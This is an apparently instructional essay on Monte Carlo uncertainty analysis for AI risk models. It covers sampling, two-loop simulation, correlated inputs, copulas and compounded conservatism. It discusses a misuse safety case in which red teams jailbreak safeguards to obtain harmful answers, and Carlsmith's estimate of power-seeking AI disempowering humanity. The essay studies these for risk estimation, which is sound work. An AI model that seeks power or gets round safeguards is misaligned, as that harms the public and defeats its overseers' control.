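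McKay, Beckman and Conover (2000), in *A Comparison of Three Methods for Selecting Values of Input Variables*, first published in 1979, compared sampling methods on a reactor-safety code that simulates the loss of pressure in a burst water pipe. The code had four uncertain inputs, and they drew 50 samples of 16 runs each with every method. The estimates of mean pressure from Latin hypercube samples varied about a quarter as much as those from random samples. The paper also proves that Latin hypercube sampling does no worse than random sampling when the output moves in only one direction as each input rises, and the quantity being estimated moves in only one direction as the output rises. A product of positive inputs meets the first condition, and its mean and percentiles meet the second.

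The gain from Latin hypercube sampling can still be small, because it removes the error that comes from each input separately but leaves the error that comes from how the inputs combine. In a product with long tails, most of the variance of the result comes from several inputs being high in the same run. For the illustrative example with a large sample, the method would cut the standard error of the mean only from 7.6% to 7.0%, though it would cut that of the median from 2.5% to 1.5%. Kucherenko, Albrecht and Saltelli (2011), in *Comparison of Latin Hypercube and Quasi Monte Carlo Sampling Techniques*, warn that for integrals over many inputs it can be no better than ordinary random sampling, because it spreads points evenly along each input but not through the whole space. An analyst might as well use it, since it takes no extra effort, but it does not justify cutting the number of runs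 unless repeated simulations agree.

### Two loops

The simulation so far has sampled only epistemic uncertainty. Each run produces a yearly frequency λ but does not simulate whether a catastrophe occurs. The two-phase simulation in Paté-Cornell's level 5 adds that chance variation. Its outer loop draws the inputs, and its inner loop simulates histories for each draw.

*Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the two layers with a structure that fails if the load on it exceeds its strength. Strength varies around a mean of 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and load around 20 with a standard deviation of 4, so the probability of failure is 0.27%. But the engineer has estimated the mean strength from limited data. If the true mean is 45, the probability is 1.0%, and if it is 55, the probability is 0.06%. The outer loop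 would draw the mean strength and the inner loop the actual strength and load, which gives a distribution of failure probabilities. A single loop that drew all three together would give only one probability, without showing how uncertain the engineer is about it.

Murray and colleagues use a single loop over the epistemic inputs in their AI risk models and omit the inner loop for simplicity. For a constant λ and one kind of catastrophe, this loses nothing because a formula replaces the inner loop. An inner loop is needed when harm varies between events, or when one event changes the odds of another, for instance because a second outbreak arrives while hospitals are still full from the first.

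Two-loop results are easy to misread. According to *Separation of aleatory and epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic assessments*, which deals with leaks and ruptures, the two-loop method suits problems in which a distribution's parameters are uncertain. If an analyst knows the distributions and only moves some of the random variables to the outer loop, the failure probability is still one fixed number, and the resulting band shows how sensitive it is to those variables.

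Deciding which loop an input belongs in also takes judgement. A National Academies review of earthquake hazard methods found the split between epistemic and aleatory uncertainty ambiguous, since it changes with the analyst's choice of model. A practical test is to ask whether the same unknown value would apply again next time. A safeguard's failure rate is the same for every attacker until someone changes the safeguard, so the simulation should draw it once per history. Attacker skill varies between attempts, so the simulation should draw a new value for each attempt.

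### Why an uncertain frequency links the years

If the annual rate λ is known, the years are independent, and the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is 1 − exp(−10λ). When λ is uncertain, the years become dependent for anyone estimating the risk, because they share the same unknown λ. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, make this point about engineering structures. Epistemic uncertainty can create dependence among random events, and an analyst who does not model it separately from aleatory uncertainty may miss that dependence.

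In the illustrative example, the chance of a catastrophe in any one year is 0.075%. If one happens in the first year, the chance of another in the second year is 2.8%, 37 times as high, because the first catastrophe is strong evidence that λ is near the top of its range.

To get the ten-year risk right, the analyst computes 1 − exp(−10λ) for every stored row and then averages the results. Averaging λ first and applying the formula once is quicker but generally gives the wrong answer.

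| Over ten years (illustrative) | λ fixed at its mean | Averaged over the rows |
|---|---|---|
| At least one catastrophe | 0.76% | 0.69% |
| Two or more | 0.003% | 0.05% |

The shortcut slightly overstates the chance of at least one catastrophe and understates the chance of several by a factor of almost 18. Catastrophes cluster in the rows with a high λ, so the same expected number falls into fewer decades. The shortcut would badly mislead a government deciding whether to stockpile for one emergency or two.

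Both columns assume that λ stays constant for ten years, which is doubtful for AI because developers replace models and safeguards within months. How an analysis treats change over time can matter as much as how it treats uncertainty. *Two-Dimensional Monte Carlo Simulation and Beyond* (Simon, 1999) compared four methods on data from a contaminated US lake where people ate the fish. The high-end risk estimates differed by a factor of about 16, from 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ to 3.3 × 10⁻³. The lowest came from the method that let the contamination change over time.

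### Passing results from one model to the next

The output of one model is often the input of another. For example, a team that tests safeguards may give its results to a second team that models attackers, and the second team will probably ask for a number.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out such a chain. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents it as a way to connect safeguard tests to deployment decisions. In the first model, the developer pays a red team to try to get past the safeguards and obtain answers to a set of harmful requests. Each member produces a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent. The developer adjusts these curves to reflect safeguards tested separately, such as account bans, then combines the curves into a joint distribution of time spent and requests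 fulfilled.

The second model, the uplift model, asks what the delay does to attackers. Threat experts estimate how long attackers are willing to spend and how the chance of success grows with the time they put in. The safeguards stretch that second curve. An attacker who needs r requests, and who could make Q requests a week with an unrestricted AI model, now needs

r/Q + E(r) weeks

where E(r) is the time it takes to get past the safeguards r times. The model averages the chance of success over the time attackers will spend, then multiplies by the yearly number of attempts and the damage per success. Subtracting the same calculation for a world without the AI assistant leaves the uplift.

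E(r) is a random variable in this model, and replacing it with its mean could change the answer completely. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack needs eight weeks of work with an unrestricted AI model, and the attacker will give up after twelve weeks in total. Getting past the safeguards takes either one week or eleven, with equal probability. The mean is six weeks, which brings the total to fourteen, so a calculation that uses the mean gives zero risk. But half the time the attacker gets past the safeguards in one week and finishes in nine. Passing on only the range can also give the wrong answer. If the next modeller assumes that all values between one and eleven weeks are equally likely, the attacker's calculated chance of finishing is 30% instead of 50%.

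A stage can safely pass on a quantity's mean instead of its full distribution only if the next model just multiplies by it, the user wants only the mean of the final result, and the quantity is independent of everything else in the chain. The uplift model uses means in this way for the yearly number of attempts and the damage per success. Any threshold or nonlinear function downstream violates the first condition.

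Reporting a separate distribution for each output also loses the correlation between outputs. A tester who finds a general-purpose jailbreak is quick on both the first request and the hundredth. If the first team reports separate distributions for these two times, the second team will combine fast starts with slow finishes, a pattern no tester produced. The first team can avoid this by storing each draw as a numbered row containing all its outputs and any inputs that the second model also uses. The second model then runs once per row, without reordering anything. If it is too slow for 10,000 rows, it can run on 500 complete rows chosen at random.

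The same rule applies when the result is a difference between two runs of a model. Suppose AI doubles the chance that an attempt succeeds in the illustrative example and changes nothing else, so that it doubles the risk in every row. If the analyst simulates the worlds with and without AI using fresh draws for each and compares them row by row, AI will appear to lower the risk in 40% of the rows, because the other uncertainties are much larger than a factor of two. If the analyst uses the same draws for both worlds, the comparison shows the risk exactly doubling in every row.

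Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They concede that some of its assumptions are false but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative. One assumption is that attempts are independent. A jailbreak posted online would break this assumption by helping many attackers at once. For a given average success rate, the average number of successes would stay the same, but several successes in one year would be more likely. They simulate this case separately, with a universal jailbreak appearing on a chosen date and attackers starting their attempts at random times. With their example parameters, the risk takes three months to cross the developer's threshold. That simulation is an inner loop around a single set of inputs. An outer loop that varied the inputs would give a distribution of times, which a developer who has promised to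 respond within one month could use to estimate the probability that the risk crosses the threshold sooner than that.

### When the errors go together

So far, the example has treated the uncertainties about its four inputs as independent. Conditional probabilities account for dependence between the events. If 5%, 2% and 10% were unconditional probabilities, the chance of all three events could be anywhere from zero to 2%, even though their product is 0.01%. But the experts' errors in estimating the conditional probabilities may still be linked.

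Apostolakis and Kaplan drew attention to this second kind of dependence in 1981. Suppose a developer installs two filters of the same type, whose failures are independent once the failure rate is known, and the rate has the illustrative safeguards distribution with a mean of 7.1%. The filters share one unknown rate, so a simulation should draw it once in each run and square it. The average of these squares, 1.03%, is the chance that both filters fail. Drawing a separate rate for each filter would give 0.51%, the square of the mean, which is about half the correct estimate.

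The inputs in an AI risk model are not copies of each other, but their errors can have common causes. If experts have underestimated what the next AI model can do, they have probably given figures that are too low for the number of attempts, the failure of safeguards and the success of attacks, all at the same time. The variance of the log frequency then has extra terms:

variance = Σσᵢ² + 2 × Σρᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ

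The second sum runs over all pairs of inputs, and ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between the logarithms of inputs i and j. With a correlation of 0.3 between every pair, the variance rises from 4.07 to 7.39.

| Correlation between log inputs (illustrative) | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.8 × 10⁻³ |
| 0.1 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 4.2 × 10⁻³ |
| 0.3 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.0 × 10⁻³ | 8.7 × 10⁻³ |

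A modest correlation of 0.3 makes the mean about five times higher, even though it leaves each expert's answer about each input unchanged. Much of that increase comes from extreme draws, but little of it is due to impossible probabilities. Draws in which some probability exceeds 1 contribute less than a tenth of the mean, and setting those probabilities to 1 lowers the mean by only about 2%.

Correlation also makes the simulation less accurate. The standard deviation is now 40 times the mean, so 10,000 runs estimate the mean with a standard error of about 40% (somewhat less if impossible values are set to 1). Fixing λ at its mean also becomes a worse shortcut for the ten-year risk. It gives a 3.9% chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years, compared with 2.0% from averaging over the rows.

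### Shared parents

If the analyst can name the common cause, the clearest way to represent it is as a separate variable, called a parent. Murray and colleagues describe adding a parent, such as the attacker's skill, that influences several steps of the attack. The simulation draws the parent first and then the inputs that depend on it.

A single parent can reproduce the correlation of 0.3 in the table. Let C be a standard normal variable that stands for how far AI capabilities exceed what the experts expected, and let each input be

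Xᵢ = mᵢ × exp(σᵢ(√0.3 × C + √0.7 × eᵢ))

Here mᵢ is the median of the input and eᵢ is a standard normal variable specific to that input. Each input keeps the median and interval that the experts gave it. But if C is at its 95th percentile, the median frequency of catastrophe is 3.3 × 10⁻³, which is 33 times the original figure. The analyst can show a decision maker this median and explain what the world would look like in that case, which is harder to do with a correlation coefficient.

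Naming the cause of a correlation also makes the analyst consider whether it is positive or negative. Murray and colleagues note that more actors may attack when success is more likely, which would correlate attempts and success positively. The correlation could also be negative, since there may be many attempts with a low success rate if most attackers turn out to be amateurs, and few attempts with a high rate if most are well-funded groups. In the example, a correlation of 0.3 between only attempts and success raises the mean from 7.7 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.2 × 10⁻³, while a correlation of −0.3 lowers it to 5.1 × 10⁻⁴. An analyst who includes only the positive correlations will therefore overstate the risk.

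### One expert at a time

Some experts are pessimistic about every stage and others are optimistic throughout. A simulation can preserve this pattern by choosing one expert at random for each run and drawing all inputs from that expert's distributions, as Murray and colleagues do.

Suppose two hypothetical experts are certain of their estimates. One gives twice the illustrative median for all four inputs, and the other gives half of it. If each simulation run takes all its inputs from one randomly chosen expert, the frequency is either 16 times or one-sixteenth of 10⁻⁴, with a mean of 8.0 × 10⁻⁴. If each run instead chooses an expert separately for each input, it can combine the pessimist's estimate of attempts with the optimist's estimate of safeguards, and the mean falls to 2.4 × 10⁻⁴.

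The method requires the same experts to give estimates for every stage, which is impossible when the stages need different specialists. It also captures only differences between experts, so the draws do not reflect errors that the whole panel shares.

### Copulas

An analyst who suspects that two inputs are correlated but cannot name the cause can impose the correlation with a copula, which is a joint distribution of the inputs' percentiles. It specifies how often the two inputs are high together without changing either input's distribution. For the common Gaussian copula, the analyst draws one standard normal variable per input with the chosen correlations, converts each to a percentile, and looks up the input's value at that percentile. This replaces only the first step of the ordinary procedure.

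Ordinary Latin hypercube sampling stratifies each input but does not account for relationships between inputs, as *Improved multivariate sampling* (2009) points out. The paper cites a method by Iman and Conover for adding correlations, in which the analyst reorders each input's sampled values until their ranks follow the desired pattern. Each input still has exactly one value from each slice of its range.

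Few experts can say whether a correlation of 0.3 is right, but they can answer a question such as: "Suppose you learned that the safeguards fail 20% of the time, the top of your interval. What would your median for an attempt's success be then?" With a Gaussian copula and lognormal inputs, a correlation of ρ multiplies the median by 5^ρ, where 5 is the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median for success. If an expert's median would rise from 2% to 3.2%, the implied correlation is 0.3. The question has to make clear that the expert has learned the safeguards' true failure rate, not just that the attacker got past them, because the usual estimate of success already assumes that the attacker did.

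Two pairs of inputs can have the same correlation but differ in how often both inputs are extreme together. With a Gaussian copula and a correlation of 0.3, an input has a 14% chance of being in its top 5% when the other is. For the top 1 in 1,000, that chance drops to 1.5%. With a t copula of four degrees of freedom and the same correlation parameter, the chance levels off near 16% as the threshold becomes more extreme. The t copula may suit AI better if one large error about capabilities could distort the estimates at every stage. No data can decide between the two copulas, so the analyst should try both if the result depends on the far tail.

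### Bounds that hold whatever the dependence

An analyst who does not want to choose a correlation can compute bounds that hold under any pattern of dependence. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues review methods for this when information about dependence is incomplete, in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling Dempster-Shafer theory and probability bounds analysis*. The result is a probability box, a pair of curves between which the true cumulative distribution must lie.

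One such limit, on the 95th percentile, takes only a few lines. Consider the 5% of runs with the highest frequencies. The 95th percentile is the lowest frequency among them, so its logarithm cannot exceed their average log frequency. That average is the sum of the averages of the four log inputs over the same runs, and no input can average more over those runs than it does over its own top 5%. The top 5% of a normal distribution averages 2.063 standard deviations above the centre. The four σ values add up to 3.889, so the 95th percentile can be at most

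10⁻⁴ × exp(2.063 × 3.889) = 0.30 catastrophes a year

This is about 110 times the value for independent inputs. The same argument applied to the lowest 95% of runs gives a lower limit of 6.6 × 10⁻⁵.

The upper limit on the 95th percentile of the product is higher than perfect correlation would give. If all four inputs always sat at the same percentile, the 95th percentile of the product would be the product of the four 95th percentiles, 0.06 a year. To raise it further, all four inputs must be in their top 5% in the same runs, but with the most extreme values of one paired with less extreme values of the others. This pairing raises the lowest product among those runs. Nothing in the AI misuse scenario suggests such an arrangement, so the limit is too pessimistic to use as an estimate. Perfect correlation does, however, give the highest possible mean, which is about 0.11 a year when probabilities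 above 1 are set to 1.

The limits are still useful for decisions. Suppose a developer would deploy only if the 95th percentile of risk were below one catastrophe in 100 years. The illustrative example meets this threshold with independent inputs (2.8 × 10⁻³) and narrowly meets it with a correlation of 0.3 (8.7 × 10⁻³), but the upper limit of 0.30 far exceeds it. The decision therefore depends on a correlation that nobody has measured, and the analyst should spend the next hour with the experts on estimating it before refining any single input. If the upper limit had been below 0.01, the analyst could have ignored the dependence.

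## Which summary of the result to use

The simulation of the four-stage example, whose numbers are all illustrative, gave a median of one catastrophe in 10,000 years and a mean of one in 1,300 years. Both figures are correct, and either could be reported as "the risk". The mean is the right figure for most decisions, even though it lies at the 84th percentile of the distribution, which makes the odds more than five to one that the true frequency is lower.

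### Why the mean is so far above the median

Suppose each of the four inputs is equally likely to be three times its central value or a third of it. That gives sixteen equally likely combinations. In six of them, two inputs are high and two are low, so the errors cancel. If all four are low, the product is 1/81 of its central value, and if all four are high, it is 81 times that value. The all-high combination therefore raises the average far more than the all-low combination lowers it. The average is 7.7 times the central value, and the all-high combination alone accounts for about two-thirds of it.

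The same holds for the lognormal inputs in the example, whose ratios of mean to median are 2.66 for attempts, 1.43 for the safeguards, 1.61 for success and 1.25 for the response. These ratios multiply when the inputs are independent, which again gives 7.7. A model with eight stages as uncertain as these four would have a mean 59 times its median, so the choice of summary matters more in models with more stages.

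### What each summary answers

| Question (illustrative example) | Summary | Value |
|---|---|---|
| How many catastrophes should we expect per year? | Mean | 7.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Which frequency is the truth equally likely to be above or below? | Median | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Which frequency are we 95% sure the truth does not exceed? | 95th percentile | 2.8 × 10⁻³ |
| How likely is the true frequency to be below 1 in 1,000 years? | Share of runs below it | 87% |

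Expected loss depends on the mean. If an insurer covered 1,000 unrelated hazards, each with the distribution in the example, it would pay for 0.77 catastrophes a year on average. If it set its premiums by the median, it would collect enough for only 0.1 and go bankrupt. A government that faces only one such hazard can't average over a thousand, but it still has to weigh that hazard against others, and it needs the mean to compare them.

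Much of the mean comes from the top 1% of runs, the part of the distribution that experts know least about. The median would hardly change if those runs were wrong. An analyst should therefore report the mean, the median and the 90% interval, and say how much of the mean comes from the top 1%.

The geometric mean is another common summary. For a lognormal distribution it equals the median, so half the distribution lies below it. For probabilities, analysts usually take the geometric mean of the odds, described earlier as a way to pool experts' estimates. One dispute about AI risk was over whether that number can also be used as the probability of a catastrophe.

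### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the probability that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as science or strategy, and make plans with an accurate understanding of what gaining power would do for them. Each probability in the table is conditional on the premises above it.

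| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
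| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and called it "highly-unstable". In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. He also listed reasons to distrust a product of this kind. People may not fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and they dislike giving very high probabilities, so each extra premise tends to lower the total. The product is also a lower bound, since a power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe without all six premises being true. But a short argument can hide how many things have to happen, so he did not conclude that a direct guess would be better.

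Carlsmith gives no interval for any of his six probabilities. A single probability that someone would bet on is the mean of whatever distribution they have in mind, so their product, 5.1%, is also a mean if Carlsmith's uncertainties about the premises are independent.

### Froolow's 1.6%

In 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, offered prizes for arguments that would change its estimates of AI risk. It put the chance of catastrophe from an out-of-control artificial general intelligence (AGI) at about 15% if someone builds one. *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022), an entry by a health economist who writes as Froolow, arrived at 1.6%.

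Froolow adapted Carlsmith's premises to the fund's question and surveyed readers of three online forums where people discuss AI risk. Of the 42 who responded, 14 described themselves as experts to some degree. The survey assumed that someone builds AGI, set no deadline, and excluded catastrophes people cause deliberately, so its results are not directly comparable with Carlsmith's 5%. The six average answers ranged from 57% to 97%, and their product was 18.7%. When Froolow asked for the overall risk directly, the average answer was 23.2%.

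Froolow then ran a simulation 5,000 times. Each run picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six questions, usually from six different people, and multiplied the answers. The geometric mean of the odds across runs corresponded to a probability of 1.6%. About 51% of the runs gave a risk below 3%, and around 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. Froolow concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%, and that people had overestimated it because they expect high and low guesses to cancel.

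High and low guesses don't cancel out in a product of probabilities. Six stages at 60% each give 4.7%. Lowering one stage to 10% reduces the product to 0.8%, but raising that stage to 100% instead increases it only to 7.8%. A run with one very low answer therefore has a low result whatever the other five answers are.

However, this does not explain the drop from 18.7% to 1.6%, because the two figures are different kinds of averages of the answers. In reply to readers, Froolow calculated several other averages from the same questionnaires.

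| Calculation from the survey answers | Risk |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds for each question, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then take the arithmetic mean | 17.3% |
| Arithmetic mean for each question, then multiply | 9.7% |
| Mix answers from different people, multiply, then take the arithmetic mean | 9.65% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then take the geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |
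| Mix answers from different people, multiply, then take the geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |

The simulation barely changed the arithmetic mean, which was 9.65% with it and 9.7% without it. The two means should agree when the draws are independent, and the small difference probably comes from questions that some people skipped.

Very low answers sharply lower the geometric mean of odds, as the earlier pooling example showed, and answers near 100% sharply raise it. For answers of 50%, 90% and 99%, the geometric mean of odds gives 90.6%, while the arithmetic mean is 79.7%. Using the geometric mean raised the averages for the individual questions, because many answers were close to 100%, and lowered the average of the products, because many of those were close to zero. This is largely why Froolow's 18.7% and 1.6% differ by a factor of nearly 12.

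Mixing answers from different people also lowered the result. Respondents who gave high answers to one question tended to give high answers to others, and keeping each person's answers together raises the arithmetic mean from 9.65% to 17.3%. The simulation in the previous section that chose a new expert for every input had the same effect. 17.3% is the better summary of the survey if the correlation between answers reflects real beliefs about how the stages are connected, but the case for keeping the correlation is weaker if it reflects general optimism or pessimism.

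The 1.6% also depends heavily on a few low answers. When Froolow removed outlying answers, including the lowest tenth for each question, the geometric mean rose to about 7%. Before the analysis, Froolow had replaced answers of 0% with 1% and answers of 100% with 99%, because the odds would otherwise be zero or infinite. Replacing 0% with 0.01% would have been equally defensible, and would have lowered the geometric mean while barely changing the arithmetic mean.

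### Betting odds and expected loss

Critics of the essay objected that a geometric mean cannot serve as betting odds, which the fund had asked for. One of their examples was a risk that is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The arithmetic mean is 25%. The geometric mean of the odds (1 to 99 and 49 to 51) is about 0.099, which converts to a probability of 9%.

Suppose someone offers a bet that pays $80 if the event happens and costs $20 if it does not. The bet gains $5 on average if the probability is 25%, and loses $11 if it is 9%. We can check which figure is right by considering 1,000 separate bets of this kind. The probability is 1% in about 500 of them, which gives 5 wins, and 49% in the other 500, which gives 245. The 250 wins bring in $20,000 and the 750 losses cost $15,000, leaving a profit of $5,000 that anyone who relied on the geometric mean would have turned down.

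Froolow's distribution leads to the same objection. If there is a 5% chance that the risk is at least 50%, those cases alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe. The total therefore cannot be 1.6%, even if the risk is zero in every other case.

Supporters of the geometric mean replied that it has a good record for combining forecasts. That is a reason to use it to pool different people's estimates of the same quantity. But once an analyst has settled on a distribution for what might be true, the probability of the event is the arithmetic mean of that distribution. One critic proposed pooling the experts' estimates geometrically at each stage, carrying the distributions through the model, and betting on the arithmetic mean of the result. For this survey, geometric pooling at each stage leads towards 18.7%, so the procedure would not support the low headline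 figure.

Froolow conceded that either average was defensible but said that the distribution mattered more than any single number. In one of Froolow's analogies, a homeowner believes his house has a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder then tells him that houses wired by an electrician named Smith have a 50% chance and all others have a 1% chance. The owner's risk can still be about 10%, if there is an 18% chance that Smith wired his house. But he now has a reason to find out who did the wiring, because he should rewire the house if it was Smith and needs only ordinary precautions if it wasn't.

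This is a good argument for reporting the distribution, and it is compatible with the critics' point. Although a fair premium for next year's insurance depends only on the 10%, an inspection's value depends on the spread, because the inspection could move the owner's estimate to 1% or 50%.

The analogy requires a distribution over facts that someone could discover, such as who wired the house, but Froolow's distribution is over survey answers. A respondent who thinks that survival depends on a fair coin toss in 2040 will answer 50%. So will a respondent who thinks that alignment is equally likely to be easy, with a 1% risk, or very hard, with a 99% risk. Only the second believes that research could reveal which kind of world we live in, but the survey doesn't distinguish between them.

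For that reason, the claim that "we probably live in a low-risk world" is less informative than it seems. Anyone who gives catastrophe a 10% chance could say that it never happens in 90% of possible worlds. The claim also depends on whose estimates the essay uses. Only 35% to 40% of the runs had a risk below 3% among the self-described experts and in a variant based on the estimates of Carlsmith and his reviewers.

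### The MTAIR model

The MTAIR project (Modelling Transformative AI Risk) tested the effect of uncertainty on Carlsmith's numbers. It built an interactive version of his argument in Analytica, a program for drawing and running probabilistic models, and described it in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (2023). The funder Open Philanthropy had asked other researchers to review Carlsmith's report and give their own probabilities, and the model fits a logit-normal distribution to their answers.

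In one experiment, the modellers kept the median of each input at Carlsmith's figure and gradually widened all six distributions. The median risk fell from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean fell only slightly. Widening a logit-normal distribution around a fixed median moves its mean towards 50%, which lowers Carlsmith's four higher probabilities and raises the two at 40%. When the modellers held the means fixed instead, the mean risk did not change at all. This follows from the definition of covariance, which for two inputs x and y gives

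E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y)

Here E is the mean. If the inputs are independent, the covariance is zero and the mean of the product equals the product of the means, however wide the distributions are.

The median falls because Carlsmith's probabilities have little room to rise. Drawing 100% for the first premise multiplies the product by only 1.5, but drawing 6.5% cuts it tenfold. The median does not fall when the inputs are lognormal with fixed medians, although *A Model-based Approach* describes the fall as independent of the distribution's shape. In the four-stage example, widening the inputs would leave the median at 1 in 10,000 years and raise the mean. An analyst who reports that uncertainty "lowers" or "raises" a risk should therefore say which summary changed and what stayed fixed.

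The modellers also considered a model in which survival, rather than catastrophe, requires several conditions to hold. If humanity must solve six problems to survive, and its chances of solving them equal Carlsmith's six percentages, the chance of survival is 5% and the risk is 95%. Widening the distributions as before lowers the median chance of survival to 0.75% and so raises the median risk to 99.25%, while the mean risk stays close to 95%. Judged by the median, uncertainty therefore appears to lower the risk in Carlsmith's model and raise it in this one.

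This reversal requires assuming that disaster is the default and that several safeguards must all work to prevent it. Rewording Carlsmith's premises as negatives while keeping the same distributions would not cause it, because the median chance of no catastrophe is one minus the median risk. Researchers disagree about the assumption, and a fall in the median is not evidence for either side.

### Why the Fermi paradox is different

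Froolow took both the method and the title from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018). The paradox is that our galaxy has so many stars that other civilisations seem almost certain to exist, yet we see no sign of any. Researchers usually estimate the number of these civilisations, N, with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, from the rate of star formation to the lifetime of a detectable civilisation.

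Sandberg and colleagues use a toy model in which the probability that a star has a civilisation is the product of nine factors. Each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 0.2. If every factor is set to its mean of 0.1, the product is one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars would have 100 civilisations on average. The chance of an empty galaxy is then 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But when a simulation draws the factors at random, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time. The mean is still 100 civilisations, but the median is about 9.

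"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" based its main result on distributions that reflect current scientific knowledge. The rate at which life begins was by far the most uncertain, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The mean of N, the number of civilisations in the galaxy, was 27 million, but the median was 0.32 and there was a 52% chance that N was below 1. An empty galaxy should therefore not surprise us, despite the high mean.

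*A Model-based Approach* explains why this reasoning works for aliens but not for Carlsmith's question. Whether we are alone depends on how much of the distribution of N lies below about 1, which is a question about a quantile. Once N is large enough to make other civilizations nearly certain, the difference between a thousand and a billion doesn't matter. Uncertainty moves more of the distribution below 1, so it makes an empty galaxy more likely. The probability of an AI catastrophe is instead the mean of the possible risks, so a high-risk case counts in proportion to its risk.

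Suppose a fair coin toss determines the number of civilisations in the galaxy, with 10 billion for heads and none for tails. The mean is 5 billion, but there is a 50% chance that the galaxy is empty. If the toss instead determines whether the risk of catastrophe is 33% or 3%, the probability of catastrophe is the mean, 18%.

A question like Fermi's can also arise for an AI risk model. Suppose the illustrative four-stage model described a hazard that stayed the same for 10,000 years. How surprising would it be to find no catastrophe in that time? The mean frequency implies 7.7 expected catastrophes, and fixing the frequency at that mean gives a 0.05% chance of none. Averaging the chance of none over the simulation's rows gives about 41%. A long safe record would therefore be unsurprising, even though the mean was the right basis for the insurer's premium at the start.

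## From conservative bounds to best estimates

A conservative bound is quick to compute, because the analyst picks one pessimistic value for each input and multiplies. With all four inputs of the four-stage example (whose numbers are all illustrative) at their 95th percentiles, the result is

10 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.06 catastrophes a year

or one in about 17 years. It is tempting to call this the 95th percentile of the risk, since every number in it is a 95th percentile. But the simulation put the 95th percentile at 2.8 × 10⁻³, so 0.06 is 22 times too high for that label. It is also 78 times the mean. If the experts' distributions are right, the chance that the true frequency exceeds it is about 1 in 1,300.

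### How pessimism compounds

Risk analysts call this effect compounded conservatism or, as Bogen (1994), in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, also has it, "creeping safety". For lognormal inputs its size follows from a short formula. Moving every input z standard deviations above its centre on the log scale raises the log of the product by z times the sum of the σ values. The standard deviation of the product is smaller than that sum, because independent errors partly cancel. The product therefore ends up

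z × (σ₁ + … + σₙ) / √(σ₁² + … + σₙ²)

standard deviations above its own centre. For the example this is 1.645 × 3.889/2.018 = 3.17, which is the 99.92nd percentile. If all n inputs are equally uncertain, the formula reduces to z × √n, and the hidden pessimism grows quickly with the number of stages.

| Equally uncertain, independent inputs, all at their 95th percentile | Chance that the true value exceeds the result |
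|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 20 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 |
| 4 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 8 | 1 in 600,000 |

Pessimism compounds less when one input is far more uncertain than the others, because errors in the other inputs can then offset little of its error. It also compounds less when the experts' errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.3 between every pair of inputs in the example, the chance of exceeding 0.06 rises from 1 in 1,300 to about 1 in 108. With perfect correlation it is 1 in 20, so 0.06 would be the 95th percentile, as labelled. Nobody can tell how pessimistic a bound is without some view of the distributions and their dependence, which the bound was meant to make unnecessary.

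Uneven pessimism can also reverse a comparison. Suppose the developer in the example could replace its safeguards with a different kind that experts understand better. The current safeguards have a median failure rate of 5% and a 95th percentile of 20%. The new ones have a median of 8% and a 95th percentile of 12%. Switching would raise the mean failure rate from 7.1% to 8.2%, and the expected number of catastrophes by 16%. But the conservative bound would fall by 40%, from 0.06 to 0.036, which would make the change look like an improvement.

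### Measured cases from contaminated land

The best-documented cases come from Superfund, the US programme for cleaning up contaminated sites. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted no more than 5% to 10% of the people potentially exposed at a site to face a risk above its goal. *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments* (Burmaster and Harris, 1993) argued that the agency's guidance combined so many cautious values that clean-ups went far beyond that goal.

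Poulter (1998), in *Monte Carlo Simulation in Environmental Risk Assessment*, reports an example in which people swallow soil contaminated with chloroform. New Jersey's environmental department had used upper-bound values for three exposure factors and calculated a risk of 8.3 × 10⁻⁶. The 95th percentile from a Monte Carlo simulation was 9.5 × 10⁻⁷, nearly nine times lower. Poulter also reports Roy Smith's study of a Superfund site, where estimates made under EPA guidance were close to the simulated 95th percentile.

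Such different results are to be expected. *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Cullen, 1994) quantifies the effect by the ratio of the stacked estimate to the true value at the same percentile (22 in the four-stage example) and by the percentile that the stacked estimate actually reaches (99.92). Across five published simulations, compounding was dramatic in some cases and much smaller in others.

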